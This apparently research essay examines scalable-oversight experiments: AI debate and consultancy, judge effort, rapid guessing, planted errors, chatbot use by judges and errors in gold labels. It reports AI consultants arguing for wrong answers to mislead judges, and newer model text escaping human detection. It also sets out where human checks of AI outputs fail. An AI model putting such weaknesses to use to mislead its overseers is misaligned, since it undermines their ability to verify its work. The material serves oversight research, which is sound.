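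An experimenter can also make it harder to skim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people recruited on Prolific had to keep each turn of a debate on screen for a minimum time and mark it as read before they could continue. The researchers dropped 31 of the 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. The rest earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. These rules make it likely that judges read the debate, but they don't ensure that judges compared the two sides' claims.

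### Good judges with weak debaters

Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The judges came from the same pool and worked under the same rules, but debate no longer helped. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. If skilled, motivated judges were enough to make debate work, it should have helped in these sessions too.

The transcripts suggest why it didn't. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quoted material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. As a consultant, it was also worse than humans at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, whereas human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. This partly explains why consultancy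 looked better with AI.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges' performance depended on the debaters. When they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, which an AI judge had rated as less persuasive, human judges did worse in debates than they had in any of the GPT-4 experiments. The most common cause of a wrong verdict in the main test was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater chose its quotations badly. More careful judging can only partly make up for evidence the debaters leave out.

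Debate also didn't help Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. On the sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, judges who saw a debate scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for unaided judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These judges had access to the web, much as the readers in the NYU experiments had access to the passage, so they didn't depend on the arguments for evidence. The AI also got many of these sentences wrong, which made it a poor source of help.

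Debaters can have an advantage over a judge because they reason better, as well as because they see evidence the judge can't. Khan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a less capable model, and found that Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions alone. They suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. In another set of tests, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, and debate lowered its accuracy on nine of them. The positive results with human judges come from experiments where the judges couldn't read a story, and might not carry over to judges who can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

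Selecting judges partway through a study creates a different problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in consultancies, and the researchers then invited 51 of them, chosen for their performance, to judge debates. Judges had no access to the scientific sources and had to rely on the AI's arguments. The study included 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

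The debate judges were therefore selected and more practiced, so comparing them with all 68 consultancy judges would tend to favor debate. Comparing the 51 debate judges with their own earlier consultancy scores would remove some of that bias but add another. Each person had judged only six or seven consultancies, so if the researchers selected people on those verdicts, some were selected by luck, and their consultancy scores would overstate their ability. Selecting all the judges beforehand, then assigning each to debate and consultancy in random order, would avoid both problems.

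### Fact-checkers who improved without a bonus

Jain and colleagues' unaided fact-checkers improved between rounds from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on those where the AI was least confident. Neither gain involved a bonus. The gain on the harder sentences was about four times the difference between judges with and without a bonus.

Practice is the obvious explanation, and the one the researchers prefer. The rounds drew on the same pool of people, so many of the later judges could have done the task before. But different people from that pool may have taken part in each round, which could also raise average accuracy. Suppose half of the first-round judges averaged 70% and the other half 80%. If only the stronger half came back, average accuracy would rise from 75% to 80% even though nobody had improved. Some selection of this kind is plausible, because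 people who find a task frustrating are less likely to sign up for it again.

The one-turn debate experiment gives better evidence of the effect of practice because it followed the same people. Among workers who judged at least 50 questions in a condition, accuracy rose by about four points over time, with most of the gain coming after the first 20 questions. The tasks differ, and after each question those workers learned whether they were right. Still, their result suggests that practice accounts for a good part of the fact-checkers' gain, and a change in who took part may account for some of the rest. Comparing each returning judge's early and late scores would separate the effect of practice from the effect of changing participants.

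AI judges can also benefit from instruction. Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo four example debates with their correct answers before asking it to judge, and its accuracy rose by about six points. Its original score was therefore below what it could achieve, and neither boredom nor pay explains the gap.

Practice also changed which help was useful. The search results and quotations helped newer fact-checkers on the harder sentences but made no difference to more experienced ones, and showing the experienced fact-checkers the AI's reasoning and verdict hurt their performance. A researcher who tests an oversight method only on beginners could easily credit it with an improvement that a few hours of practice would have produced.

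Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by training their judges first and then withholding feedback. In their trials and final test with GPT-4 debaters, the judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%. The judges may still have learned somewhat, since the questions and the debaters' instructions changed from trial to trial, but the figures show no large rise.

### When judges already know the answer

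High accuracy can be as misleading as low accuracy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from QuALITY, with a time limit, and from MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. People with the assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without it. The researchers found this encouraging for scalable oversight and suggested that participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the assistant, had contributed.

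Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The same was true in a replication. Recchia and colleagues propose that some of the success came from a simple strategy in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

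A calculation with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, so they score 47.5% alone. Suppose also that the assistant is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the assistant on the other 70%, they will score 30 + 42 = 72%. That is 12 points higher than the assistant and 24.5 points higher than the person alone, even though the person didn't evaluate any of the assistant's claims.

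The advantage shrinks as the assistant improves. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the assistant alone. If it also knew everything the person knew, the advantage would disappear. Scalable oversight is meant for systems that know more than their judges, so a method that depends on judges' own knowledge would stop working on the systems developers most need to supervise.

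The link between longer conversations and wrong answers doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless, because people probably asked more about hard questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. An experimenter could test whether questioning helps by randomly limiting some participants to one message and letting others continue. The reanalysis applies most directly to the MMLU questions. On QuALITY, participants couldn't have known the answers from general knowledge, though they could find some in the passage.

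For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that are hard to answer without specialist knowledge, so participants could seldom rely on what they already knew. The participants did slightly worse than they would have by always agreeing with the AI. This fits the researchers' explanation for the earlier success, although the assistant and the questions were different.

The later debate experiments are less open to this objection because their questions concern fictional stories that judges hadn't read. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before the first argument in 91% of debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw only the question and answers scored 60%, which shows that some answers could still be guessed from the wording. When experimenters can't hide a text, they can have judges answer each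 question before seeing any AI output, then report accuracy separately for the questions the judges couldn't answer.

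## Measuring effort while judges work

Experimenters can get indirect evidence about effort by offering bonuses, extending deadlines or using better-trained judges, and then seeing whether accuracy changes. They can also record what judges do on each item. These records can serve as the manipulation check for a bonus, as the slower pace of DeepMind's paid fact-checkers did, and can show which verdicts came from judges who hardly looked at the item.

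### What the records miss

| Record | What a low value may mean | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | The judge barely read the item | Idle time, and skilled judges who work fast |
| Searches run | The judge relied on memory or trusted the AI | Whether the searches could have exposed an error |
| Sources opened | The judge looked at little evidence | Whether the judge read and understood the sources |
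| Tests written | The judge trusted the program | Whether the tests tried the inputs likely to break it |

Time is the easiest of these to record and often the least informative. A time limit can hide differences in effort, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but time can be uninformative even when judges set their own pace. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants averaged 55 seconds per table whether their verdict was right or wrong, so time couldn't show which verdicts to distrust. The time they spent on the whole task also had almost no correlation with accuracy. Slower participants did do better once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, so time gave some indication of who was careful.

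Participants also sped up, from 71 seconds per table on the first three tables to 48 on the rest. They may have put in less effort or become more familiar with the task. Everyone saw the same three tables first, and those may have taken longer to read.

A judge's searches, sources and tests are better evidence of effort than time spent, because they show what the judge did. But counting them can mislead, since an expert who goes straight to the right clause will open fewer pages than a beginner who reads five irrelevant ones. For each wrong output, the experimenter can instead decide in advance which step would expose the error, such as opening the contract at the clause the AI cited, and record whether the judge took it. If the judge never took that step, the cause is low effort or a poor search strategy. If the judge read the clause and still accepted the AI's answer, more effort of the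 same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

### Rapid guessing on school tests

Test designers have long faced a version of this problem, because students often have little reason to try on a test that doesn't affect their grades. *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test* (Wise and Kingsbury, 2015) traces the main idea to Schnipke and Scrams, who noticed in 1997 that many people taking high-stakes tests began answering almost instantly as time ran out. Schnipke and Scrams called this rapid guessing and contrasted it with solution behavior, in which the test taker tries to work out the answer. In 2005, Wise and Kong found rapid guesses throughout low-stakes tests that had no time pressure, and took them as a sign of low motivation. Their measure, response-time effort, is the share of a person's answers that count as solution behavior.

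Calculating response-time effort requires a time threshold for each question. Wise and Kingsbury used 10% of the average time students had previously taken on the question, up to 10 seconds. They applied this to the mathematics tests of 285,230 American students. About 1% of the answers were rapid guesses, and these were right 21% of the time. Nearly all the questions had five options, so random guesses would have been right about 20% of the time. The slower answers were right 52% of the time. About 2% of students had a response-time effort below 0.90, the level at which Wise has suggested treating a score as invalid.

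The accuracy of the fast answers shows whether they were guesses. If skilled students had given many of them, more than a fifth would have been right. An experimenter can run the same check on judges, but a judge who instantly accepts everything may score well above chance. Checking only the fast verdicts on wrong outputs is safer, because a judge who accepts everything gets all of those wrong.

Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built rapid guessing into the scoring itself. Their effort-moderated model belongs to item response theory, which estimates a person's ability from their answers while allowing for the difficulty of each question. In a simple version that Wise and Kingsbury describe, the probability that someone of ability θ answers question *j* correctly is:

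*P*<sub>*j*</sub>(θ) = *SB*<sub>*j*</sub> × e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> / (1 + e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>) + (1 − *SB*<sub>*j*</sub>) × 1/*m*<sub>*j*</sub>

*SB*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the person took at least the threshold time and 0 if they answered faster. The difficulty of the question is *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, and someone whose ability equals it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number of answer options is *m*<sub>*j*</sub>. (Wise and Kingsbury call this the number of wrong options, apparently by mistake, since a random guess among five options succeeds one time in five.) For a rapid guess, only the last term remains. It doesn't contain θ, so the guess doesn't affect the estimate of ability.

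Suppose a student answers 50 five-option questions, all with a difficulty of zero. They work on 40 and get 28 right, then guess rapidly on the other 10 and get 2 right. Their response-time effort is 0.80. Ordinary scoring uses all 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and gives an ability of ln(30/20) = 0.41. Effort-moderated scoring uses only the 40 answers the student worked on, of which 70% are right, and gives ln(28/12) = 0.85. Using fewer answers also makes the estimate less precise, raising its standard error from about 0.29 to 0.35.

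The correction can be much larger. Wise and Kingsbury describe a student who did well until about halfway through a test, then guessed rapidly on 17 of the last 25 questions. If the halfway estimate of the student's ability was accurate, ordinary scoring underestimated it by about 2.5 on the same scale.

The same reasoning limits how far rapid guessing could explain why the invented judges scored only 62% on two-option questions. If a fifth of their verdicts were rapid guesses, and half of those were right, the other verdicts averaged 65% correct. For the others to average 80%, rapid guesses would have to make up 60% of all verdicts. An experimenter who finds far fewer than that can rule out rapid guessing as the main cause of the low score, but not milder forms of low effort.

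Failing to detect those milder kinds is a serious limitation. With a 10-second threshold, a fact-checker who reads one search result and gives up after 40 seconds counts as making a full effort. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note that response-time effort was designed for questions where people must select an answer before moving on. It suits a quick verdict on a short argument better than 20 minutes of web research. Rios (2021), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Parameter Estimates in the Presence of Rapid Guessing*, notes that effort-moderated scoring assumes the threshold identifies guesses correctly, and that guesses it misses distort the estimate.

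Wise and Kingsbury offer some evidence that the slower answers were real attempts. Even after a student's sixth rapid guess, the slower answers were right 53% of the time. But the test was adaptive and gave easier questions to students who were doing badly, so that everyone had about a 50% chance on each one. Students who started making half an effort would soon have received easier questions and gone back to getting about half right.

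### Pay announced just before a test

Rapid guessing can also be a sign of low ability, because a student may give up on a question they can't answer. To avoid relying on such signs, Gneezy, List and colleagues randomly varied students' motivation in two American high schools and four in Shanghai (*Measuring Success in Education*, 2019). The 2017 working paper version describes the design and reports results for 447 American students and 280 from three Shanghai schools.

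The students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers gave American students in the paid group an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills and told them that they would lose a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. Shanghai students had a similar offer in their own currency. Nobody knew about the money beforehand, so any effect had to come from effort during the test rather than extra studying.

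American students in the paid group got 1.36 to 1.59 more questions right, depending on the statistical adjustments. They attempted more questions, especially toward the end, and were more likely to get the ones they attempted right. Scores in Shanghai did not change. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that low-stakes tests partly measure how much students care about the test. They estimate that the same gain on the 2012 PISA would have lifted the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics, though this is a large extrapolation from two schools.

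The gain is about 6 percentage points, slightly less than the DeepMind bonus experiment could reliably detect. Effort can therefore have a meaningful effect that a typical judging study would miss.

The most likely explanation for the Shanghai result is that the students were already trying hard. A ceiling on scores probably wasn't the cause, because the Shanghai school with the highest scores also had the largest gain. But the money may have mattered less to these students. Comparisons between groups of judges have the same weakness. If specialists outscore crowd workers when both are paid a flat fee, some of the difference may be because the specialists care more about the task.

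### Planted errors, easy and hard

Known-answer items test effort without a bonus if some contain errors that anyone who checks would find. A judge who misses these errors probably isn't checking, while one who catches them but misses harder errors is making some effort and may lack the ability to find the harder ones.

Companies and researchers already use such items to manage crowd workers. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback using Linguistic Analysis* (2025), workers began with a page of ten known-answer items, and afterwards one item in ten was a hidden test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 got past the first page and passed the checks. But someone who completed all 50 items saw only four hidden tests. With two-option items, a judge who guessed at random would pass all four about 6% of the time, and a careful judge who got 90% of such items right would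 fail at least one 34% of the time. A few items can estimate how careful a large group is, but they are weak evidence about any one person.

Beck and colleagues planted different kinds of errors, which helps explain their participants' mistakes. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like misspellings, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures counted.

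If everyone who missed a swapped digit had accepted the AI's figure without looking, that would be 18% of participants, and the other 82% would still have caught only 38% of the rule errors (31 divided by 82). So blind acceptance can't explain most of the missed rule errors. Low effort could still explain some of the rest, because some participants may not have bothered to read the rules, which were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. A short quiz on the rules would have helped separate people who hadn't read them from people who couldn't apply them.

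In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors for more experienced judges. The system they tested, also called EduPanel, is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that EduPanel could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

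The analysis covers 26 planted errors, all of which an expert could have detected from the video. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. The false alarms matter because an expert who objected to everything would catch every error. If one AI score in 20 were wrong, judges with these rates would raise about four false alarms for every error they caught.

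Experts noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They still didn't object to 45% of the four-point errors, which turn the worst score into the best or the reverse. Some may have been unsure and chosen the middle of the agreement scale, which counted as a miss. Others may not have compared the AI's score with their own, or may have deferred to the AI. Dong and colleagues didn't vary pay or report how much of each video the experts replayed, so the cause is unclear.

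Lack of knowledge more clearly explains why judges missed one real error in the videos. The narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone. One wrote that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. A comment box can therefore reveal gaps in knowledge that planted errors and timings can't, although judges won't always be aware of those gaps.

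Experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues interpret this as experts recognizing a problem without necessarily acting on it. But keeping their own score was often the right response, because experts who rejected the AI's score had no reason to change theirs.

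The final ratings alone would have revealed little about how many errors the experts noticed. Asking the experts separately whether they agree with the AI fixes this. But in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless a reviewer overrules it, an error still gets through if the reviewer doubts the score but doesn't change it.

### When reporting an error creates work

Judges may also notice an error but not report it because reporting takes effort. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it. Everyone saw ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong.

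Participants who had to supply a correction reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures, as expected if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant in the raw comparison but disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

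According to the paper's abstract, the extra work reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The results section describes only a "weak tendency" to underreport, which fits the data better. If participants had mainly hidden errors they found, accuracy should have fallen. Having to enter a figure may instead have made them look again, and some would have realized that the AI was right when they couldn't find a better figure. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to report errors without making them worse judges overall.

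This could still be harmful where missed errors are worse than false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people find the errors and another correct them, so that reporting a problem never adds to the reporter's work. Experimenters should also make accepting an output take as much work as rejecting it, or they may mistake reluctance to fill in a form for an inability to find the error.

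The same experiment offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no effect on accuracy. The researchers think participants may already have been working hard, and note that some sent messages saying they enjoyed the task. They also acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, on top of a £1.95 fee, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence that participants couldn't have tried harder.

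### Dropping careless judges

Many experiments include attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, and discard the data from anyone who fails. This removes some useless responses, but it can bias a test of whether effort matters.

Dropping careless judges before comparing groups can hide the effect of a bonus. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives half of 200 judges a bonus, and careful judges score 80% while careless ones score 50%. Without the bonus, 60 of 100 judges are careful, so the group averages 68%. With it, 80 are careful and the group averages 74%, a gain of 6 points. If the experimenter then drops every careless judge, both groups average 80% and the bonus appears to have done nothing. Recchia and colleagues' first study ran this risk by replacing hasty participants. Removing rapid guesses before comparing the groups would hide the bonus's effect in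 the same way.

Excluding judges can also create a difference where none exists. Debates usually take longer to read than consultancies, so more judges might lose patience and fail an attention check. The judges left in the debate group would then be more diligent on average, and debate would look better than it is.

Experimenters who can't finish screening judges before assigning them to groups can keep everyone in the main comparison and separately report results that exclude careless judges. Beck and colleagues similarly repeated an analysis without the participants who had given the same verdict on all ten tables, and their main findings held.

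Dropping careless judges makes more sense when the aim is to estimate what careful judges can achieve. Even then, the rule for dropping judges should not depend on their accuracy on the scored items, because dropping the lowest scorers also removes people who were careful but unlucky.

### Judges who ask a chatbot

A judge can now avoid the work by pasting the item into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The experiment then measures the chatbot's accuracy rather than the judge's effort or ability.

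The best recent figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, Xu and Malkin suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had used a chatbot for at least one written answer. They couldn't confirm any individual case, and they counted people who only had a chatbot tidy up their writing. Each figure comes from about 50 people who were given no special instructions about AI. The gap between the platforms is too large to be chance, but the rates could easily be off by ten points or more.

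Earlier studies that Xu and Malkin review mostly fall between these extremes. One estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot on a summarizing task, and 34% of online survey participants in another said they had used one. Judges may be more or less tempted to use a chatbot than writers are. They have less typing to avoid because a verdict takes only a click, but checking a long argument is harder than giving an opinion about drones.

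Several of the judging experiments used participants from Prolific, where the problem seems smaller. QuALITY's readers and the judges in the first debate experiment came from Mechanical Turk, but they worked before ChatGPT's release. Repeating those experiments on Mechanical Turk today might produce quite different results without showing anything new about people.

The usual checks offer little protection against judges who use chatbots. Chatbots can pass ordinary attention checks and would catch many easy planted errors. Copying an item into another window and waiting for a reply takes time, so the judge won't look like a rapid guesser. Switching windows is suspicious when everything in the task is on one screen, but normal when judges are supposed to research a claim online. Records of copying and pasting are more useful. Judges who give only a verdict don't need to paste an answer, so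 the experimenter has to look for them copying the question out.

When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. Suspected use was already so rare without the request that this could be chance, but the request is easy to add. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well because it lowered the quality of the answers. No participants appeared to use an AI agent that could operate the browser and complete the whole survey, but such agents were not yet widely available. In the researchers' own tests, several agents often identified themselves as AI when asked, and declined surveys meant for people.

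A more direct safeguard for judging experiments is to include known-answer items that popular chatbots get wrong but an attentive person can answer correctly from the material on the screen. A judge who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answer on these items is probably copying from a chatbot. Experimenters would need to retest the items whenever a new model comes out.

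## Regrading by experts, and errors in the gold labels

Besides testing the judges with bonuses, longer deadlines and timing records, an experimenter can have experts regrade the outputs. If the experts grade them correctly, at least some people can check these outputs. If the experts reject many of the gold labels, the judges may have been more accurate than their score suggested.

### How to regrade

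The experts should see everything the original judges saw, but not the judges' verdicts, the gold labels or the experimental group an output came from. An expert who knows that eight of ten judges accepted an answer will hesitate to call it wrong. The experts should have no time limit, and the experimenter should pay them by the hour so that nobody gains by hurrying. At least two experts should grade each output independently and give a reason that someone else can check, such as the line where a program fails. They should settle disagreements by going back to the evidence. They need a "can't tell" option, because otherwise some of their verdicts will be guesses.

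*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. The researchers had edited the evidence in cases governed by written rules and wanted to know whether the edits worked as intended. Three reviewers examined 400 edited cases drawn at random from 6,913, without seeing each other's answers, the AI models' judgments or the intended result. They learned what kind of edit the researchers had intended only after giving a first judgment. They settled disagreements against the text and recorded their reasons. In 389 of the 400 cases, the edit was the intended one. However, the reviewers took the cases' original labels as correct, so the audit didn't check those labels, which are what most need checking in a judging experiment.

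Experts should regrade the outputs on which the judges disagreed with the gold label, along with a random sample of those on which they agreed. If experts regrade only the disagreements, every corrected label raises the judges' score, and nobody finds the cases where the judge and the label were both wrong.

### What the experts' success leaves open

Suppose experts score 93% on outputs where the original judges scored 62%. Then the outputs can be checked, at least by people with the experts' knowledge and time. But the gap doesn't show why the original judges did worse, because the experts knew more, had more time and were probably better paid.

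Separating these explanations requires the original judges to regrade too, with the same time and pay as the experts. Their improvement measures the effort gap from the earlier three-way split, and the remaining difference between them and the experts measures the skill gap.

Second attempts can be misleading. The invented judges got 38 of every 100 questions wrong, all by tossing a coin. If the experimenter offers a bonus and sends back only those 38, judges who toss the coin again will get about 19 right. The bonus will seem to have fixed half the errors, although nobody checked anything.

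The experimenter can avoid this by sending back a random mix of items and having half the judges, chosen at random, regrade them on the original terms. This comparison group also shows how much of the improvement comes from practice. Swapping items between judges helps too, since people may remember their first verdict and stick to it.

### Skilled people outside their own field

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of graduate-level science questions, offers the clearest comparison between experts and hard-working non-experts. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the four-option questions. Other experts, who had or were working toward a PhD in the same field, then answered them, as did skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could search the web, earned bonuses for correct answers and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

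The non-experts got 34% right, when guessing would have given 25%. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized in retrospect.

Low effort is a poor explanation for the 34%. These people did half an hour of paid research, far more than most judges of AI outputs do, and still scored only nine points above chance. The 31-point gap between them and the experts must come mostly from knowledge. A developer whose reviewers were in this position would need to hire chemists to check chemistry answers, because a larger bonus for the existing reviewers would achieve little.

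Even so, the result doesn't show how well non-experts can check scientific answers in general. The question writers were trying to stump people who had a search engine, so typical questions are easier. The non-experts also had to find the answer without seeing an AI's argument for one of the options. Such an argument might have helped them by giving them a fact to look up, or it might have misled them.

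The experts' 74% is probably a generous estimate of how often their answers would have matched the answer key if they had carefully rechecked them without seeing the key. They recognized their mistakes after seeing the intended answer, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could have persuaded some of them. Even at 74%, about a quarter of their answers differed from the key. Some of those questions may have been too hard for them, and others may have had a faulty key.

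### Spotting machine-written text

Sometimes judges lack a skill that is much easier to acquire than a PhD. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Each person read five texts of a little over 100 words. Those who saw texts by GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

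Clark and colleagues emphasized that the judges had no training and mostly looked at the wrong things, so that figure alone doesn't show that GPT-3's writing was indistinguishable from a person's. Nearly twice as many of the judges' comments were about form, such as spelling and style, as about meaning, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Many judges also underestimated what a machine could write; one thought that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son.

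The conditions didn't encourage close reading either. Clark and colleagues paid judges $1.25 for all five texts, based on a rate of about $10 an hour. At that rate, the pay covers about 90 seconds per text, including time to write a comment explaining the verdict.

Clark and colleagues then tried three brief kinds of training on new groups of judges. The most successful gave judges three practice texts with the correct answers and an explanation of the clues. It raised accuracy to 55% and the share of comments about meaning from 25% to 50%. The gains from the other two methods were not statistically significant. From this experiment alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that 55% is close to the best people can do.

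Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who could do far better. They gave nine freelancers the same 60 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Each freelancer earned $2 per article and had to explain each verdict in a paragraph, which is hard to do without reading the article.

| | Four people who seldom or never wrote with chatbots | Five people who often did |
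|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified as AI | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | About 52% | 3–4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

Overall accuracy was therefore about 52% for the first group and 95% for the second. Both groups got the same pay and instructions, and neither received training or feedback. The first group was also nearly as confident as the second, so its members probably saw no reason to try harder. They took elaborate vocabulary or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced group knew which particular words chatbots overuse.

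Nine people is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues first noticed the skill in one freelancer who scored almost perfectly. But they then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well, so the first result was probably not luck.

The study shows that one group of readers can score at chance on texts that another group judges almost perfectly. It doesn't prove that Clark and colleagues' judges could have spotted GPT-3 with the right experience, because the study's articles were longer and GPT-4o's text may have more recognizable patterns than GPT-3's had. A small gain from a few minutes of training doesn't rule out that possibility, since the useful experience may take months to build up.

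Such a skill can also fail when the outputs change. One of the five experienced readers identified 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound more human. The other four caught at least 87% of the articles in each of these sets. Experts who can regrade old outputs may therefore be unable to check the next model's.

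### What wrong labels do to a score

Russell and colleagues knew for certain which articles came from an AI. Most judging experiments have less certain labels. DeepMind's labels, for instance, came from three trained raters, who can make mistakes.

Suppose each item has two possible answers, the judges' true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong. A verdict matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is:

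*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. Judges who are right 95% of the time appear to be right 86% of the time, and even perfect judges would score 90%. On items with more than two options, the second term is smaller, because a judge's wrong answer may differ from the wrong label.

Rearranging the formula shows where label errors do the most damage:

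*m* − 0.5 = (*a* − 0.5)(1 − 2*e*)

Wrong labels pull the judges' measured accuracy toward chance. If 10% of labels are wrong, the gap between measured accuracy and chance shrinks by a fifth, which takes several points off a score far above chance but barely changes one near it. If the invented judges' 62% came from labels with a 10% error rate, their true accuracy was 65%. For judges with a true accuracy of 95% to score 62%, about 37% of the labels would have to be wrong.

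Label errors alone will rarely explain a very low score. They matter more when scores are high and an experimenter is deciding whether the last few missing points reflect a limit on verification. If experts score 93%, a 7% label error rate would be enough to explain the whole shortfall.

Label errors also make treatments look weaker than they are. At a 10% error rate, a bonus that really adds seven points will appear to add 5.6. Detecting the smaller difference takes over 50% more verdicts, and the experiments were often too small already.

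Errors in the gold labels also distort the false positive rate. Say 100 outputs are labeled "wrong", but 10 of them are right. A perfect judge will accept those 10 and appear to have a false positive rate of 10%. A developer might then spend money fixing a weakness that its judges don't have.

The assumption of independent errors often fails. A misleading question may lead both the labeler and the judge to the same wrong answer. In the example with *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, the measured accuracy could be as high as 95% if all the judges' mistakes were on mislabeled items, or as low as 85% if none were. People with the same background as the judges are more likely to make the same mistakes, so their labels are more likely to overstate the judges' accuracy. This is a reason to have experts regrade some of the items on which judges and labels agree.

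### How often the labels are wrong

Audits of three AI benchmarks suggest that answer keys for hard problems can have error rates well above 10%. These benchmarks test how well models solve problems, but experiments that reuse the problems to test judges also inherit the errors in the answer keys.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and hadn't been required to check the answer fully, so low effort may have contributed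 to the errors in the gold labels.

The exam's creators then ran their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports in an update that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues add that the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. An audit's error rate therefore depends partly on how it handles disagreement, and a dissenting expert isn't always right.

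The way Phan and colleagues selected questions probably made the problem worse. They rejected any question that leading AI models could already answer. A question with a wrong answer key tends to get through this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 95, the filter removes 76 good questions and leaves 19, along with all 5 bad ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%. It can rise in the same way when experimenters keep only the items that human judges get wrong.

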